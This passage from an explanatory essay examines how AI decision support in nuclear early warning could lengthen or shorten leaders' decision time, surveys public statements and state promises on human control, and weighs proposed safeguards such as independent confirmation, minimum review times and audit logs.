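AI gives leaders more time only if it shortens the assessment time (a) by more than it adds to the checking time (v). The table uses the earlier upper limits of 21 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 6 minutes for a submarine-launched one. The assessment and checking times are invented.

| Assessment | Minutes left, intercontinental missile | Minutes left, submarine-launched missile |
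|---|---|---|
| Officers take 4 minutes | 17 | 2 |
| AI takes 1 minute, nobody checks | 20 | 5 |
| AI takes 1 minute, officers check for 2 | 18 | 3 |
| AI takes 1 minute, officers check for 5 | 15 | 0 |

Amoroso and colleagues expect checking the AI's advice to use up the time it saves, and perhaps more. Software that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular alarm. AI can make perceptual errors that a person would easily avoid, and it is often hard to find out why a model produced a given output. Officers could save time by not checking, but they would then be relying on the machine in the way that the experiments on automation bias showed to be risky.

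This argument is strong for software that gives only a verdict, but weaker for software that shows people the evidence, for instance by showing immediately that one satellite has reported a launch and another, watching the same field, has not. Officers already have to make such comparisons, so a good display could reduce both a and v. Analysis was also not always the main cause of delay in false alarms. In June 1980, officers were still conferring almost half an hour after NORAD had reported that its sensors showed nothing.

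AI might also prevent some alarms from reaching leaders. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other tools could compare a heat signature with those of known missiles or recognise the unusual readings of a faulty sensor. Such fault detection might have helped with a failed chip like the one in 1980, if engineers had applied it to the communication equipment as well as the sensors.

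If AI reduced false alarms, each remaining alarm would be more convincing. In the earlier example, an alarm during a severe crisis had a 49% chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth without missing more attacks, that chance would rise to about 90%. Leaders would face far fewer alarms but would find it harder to dismiss the next false one. They would also need to know that the lower false-alarm rate still held in a crisis, when both sides move forces and jam signals in ways the software may not have encountered.

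### What is public about AI in nuclear command

In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired general who had led Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communication systems or formal decision procedures. He considered its use almost certain in neighbouring systems, including intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and office software. Output from these systems can reach a nuclear adviser without a label showing that AI helped produce it.

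By 2026 American officials were describing a larger role for AI. In March the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission and help it interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In September, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify missile and space threats.

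It is unclear from the statement whether "integral" refers to maintenance schedules, intelligence analysis or missile warning. An announcement of planned technology also doesn't show that anyone on duty uses it. There is no public data on how often such software raises false alarms, how long officers take to check it or whether they ever overrule it. Even less is public about Russian and Chinese systems. The available evidence therefore can't show whether AI has changed how much time any nuclear-armed state has to decide.

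### What states have promised

Governments have made promises mainly about the last step, the decision to launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear launches, but their agreement was a political statement without legal force, and Biden left office two months later.

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring funding for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

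In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that called for maintaining human control. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. A year earlier, Russia had also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the United States supported. Russia has generally argued that existing international law is sufficient. It did not join the Biden–Xi statement or the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France, although Jensen and colleagues count it among the seven nuclear-armed states that have promised to keep people in charge.

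The 2022 promise is the broadest because it covers informing a nuclear decision as well as executing it, which could include warning and assessment. However, Shanahan notes that the document does not mention AI. An early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence, but the published version, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, does not mention nuclear weapons.

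The 2024 statement promises human control only over the final decision. Software could detect a launch, judge it to be an attack, estimate its size, rule out an accident and recommend one of three responses, and a president who then chose one would still have kept that promise. Amoroso and colleagues observe that nuclear states have not excluded using AI to identify launches or select responses. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano warn that people who choose from options a machine has prepared may have a narrower view of the decision before they begin to consider it. For example, the president might never learn that the software had discarded a fourth option, such as waiting for radar confirmation.

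The promises had not become detailed rules by late 2026. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still described human control as a broad political principle that security agreements must turn into operational safeguards.

### Turning the promise into rules

One possible rule is to require independent confirmation before leaders treat an AI assessment as grounds for launch. A different type of sensor, whose data did not pass through the same software, would also have to detect the attack. This would address the kind of shared errors that made the five missiles reported to Petrov look convincing. But leaders who had to wait for radars that gave 15 minutes' warning would have about eight minutes to decide on a launch instead of 21. They could use the 13 minutes of waiting to consult and prepare, which might make up for some of the lost time.

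A minimum review time would suit conventional targeting, where militaries mostly create the time shortage themselves. Giving each of 1,000 targets ten minutes of human attention would take about 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can spare 21 people. Moving targets may escape in ten minutes, so the rule would need an exception for them, which commanders might be tempted to use too often.

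In nuclear warning, the same rule could mean giving up launch on warning for missiles fired from a nearby submarine. A five-minute minimum would use up most or all of the time available to decide. Many critics want to give up launch on warning in those cases anyway, but a government that is not prepared to do so would probably not accept the rule.

Engineers could also make the software show a confidence rating. This would help officers if the software was right nine times in ten when it showed 90%. Engineers can test this for possible targets in drone video by comparing thousands of labels with what was there, but they can't test it for nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. The false alarms of 1960 and 1983 both came with very high confidence ratings. A number can make a guess look like a measurement, so a warning that the software has never encountered such conditions might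 be more useful.

Tests under stress could provide evidence on whether AI advice gives people more time to decide or less. Researchers could give trained crews the same simulated alarms and the same deadline, with and without AI. They could then record how long the crews examined the evidence and how often they rejected false alarms and accepted real ones. The crews should be tired and interrupted, and the AI should sometimes be wrong. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command network during a real crisis. Such tests could still show that a system leaves people less time than they had without it.

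Other proposals concern responsibility. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to specify who answers for what at each stage of design and use. The Minab case supports this, since some officers expected the software to identify outdated intelligence, while the company said this was not its job. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints when a conflict is about to escalate, and decision logs that others can audit. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would at least allow an adviser to ask whether two agreeing reports came from the same model.

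The main objection is that other countries could not verify these safeguards. Software can't be seen from space the way a missile silo can, and a government could remove a safeguard minutes after inspectors left. Inspectors may be able to tell from logs that an officer waited five minutes before approving, but not whether the officer thought about the decision.

This objection weakens the case for a treaty more than the case for a country's own rules. A state that fears launching on a false alarm has reason to require independent confirmation whether or not its rival does the same, because the rule protects it from its own errors. Amoroso and colleagues suggest national doctrine and military manuals as a second-best route if a treaty proves impossible. An unverified promise is less reliable when slowing down gives the other side an advantage. A commander who believes that the enemy approves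 targets in seconds may think a ten-minute review risks defeat, and will want to shorten it once the fighting gets difficult.
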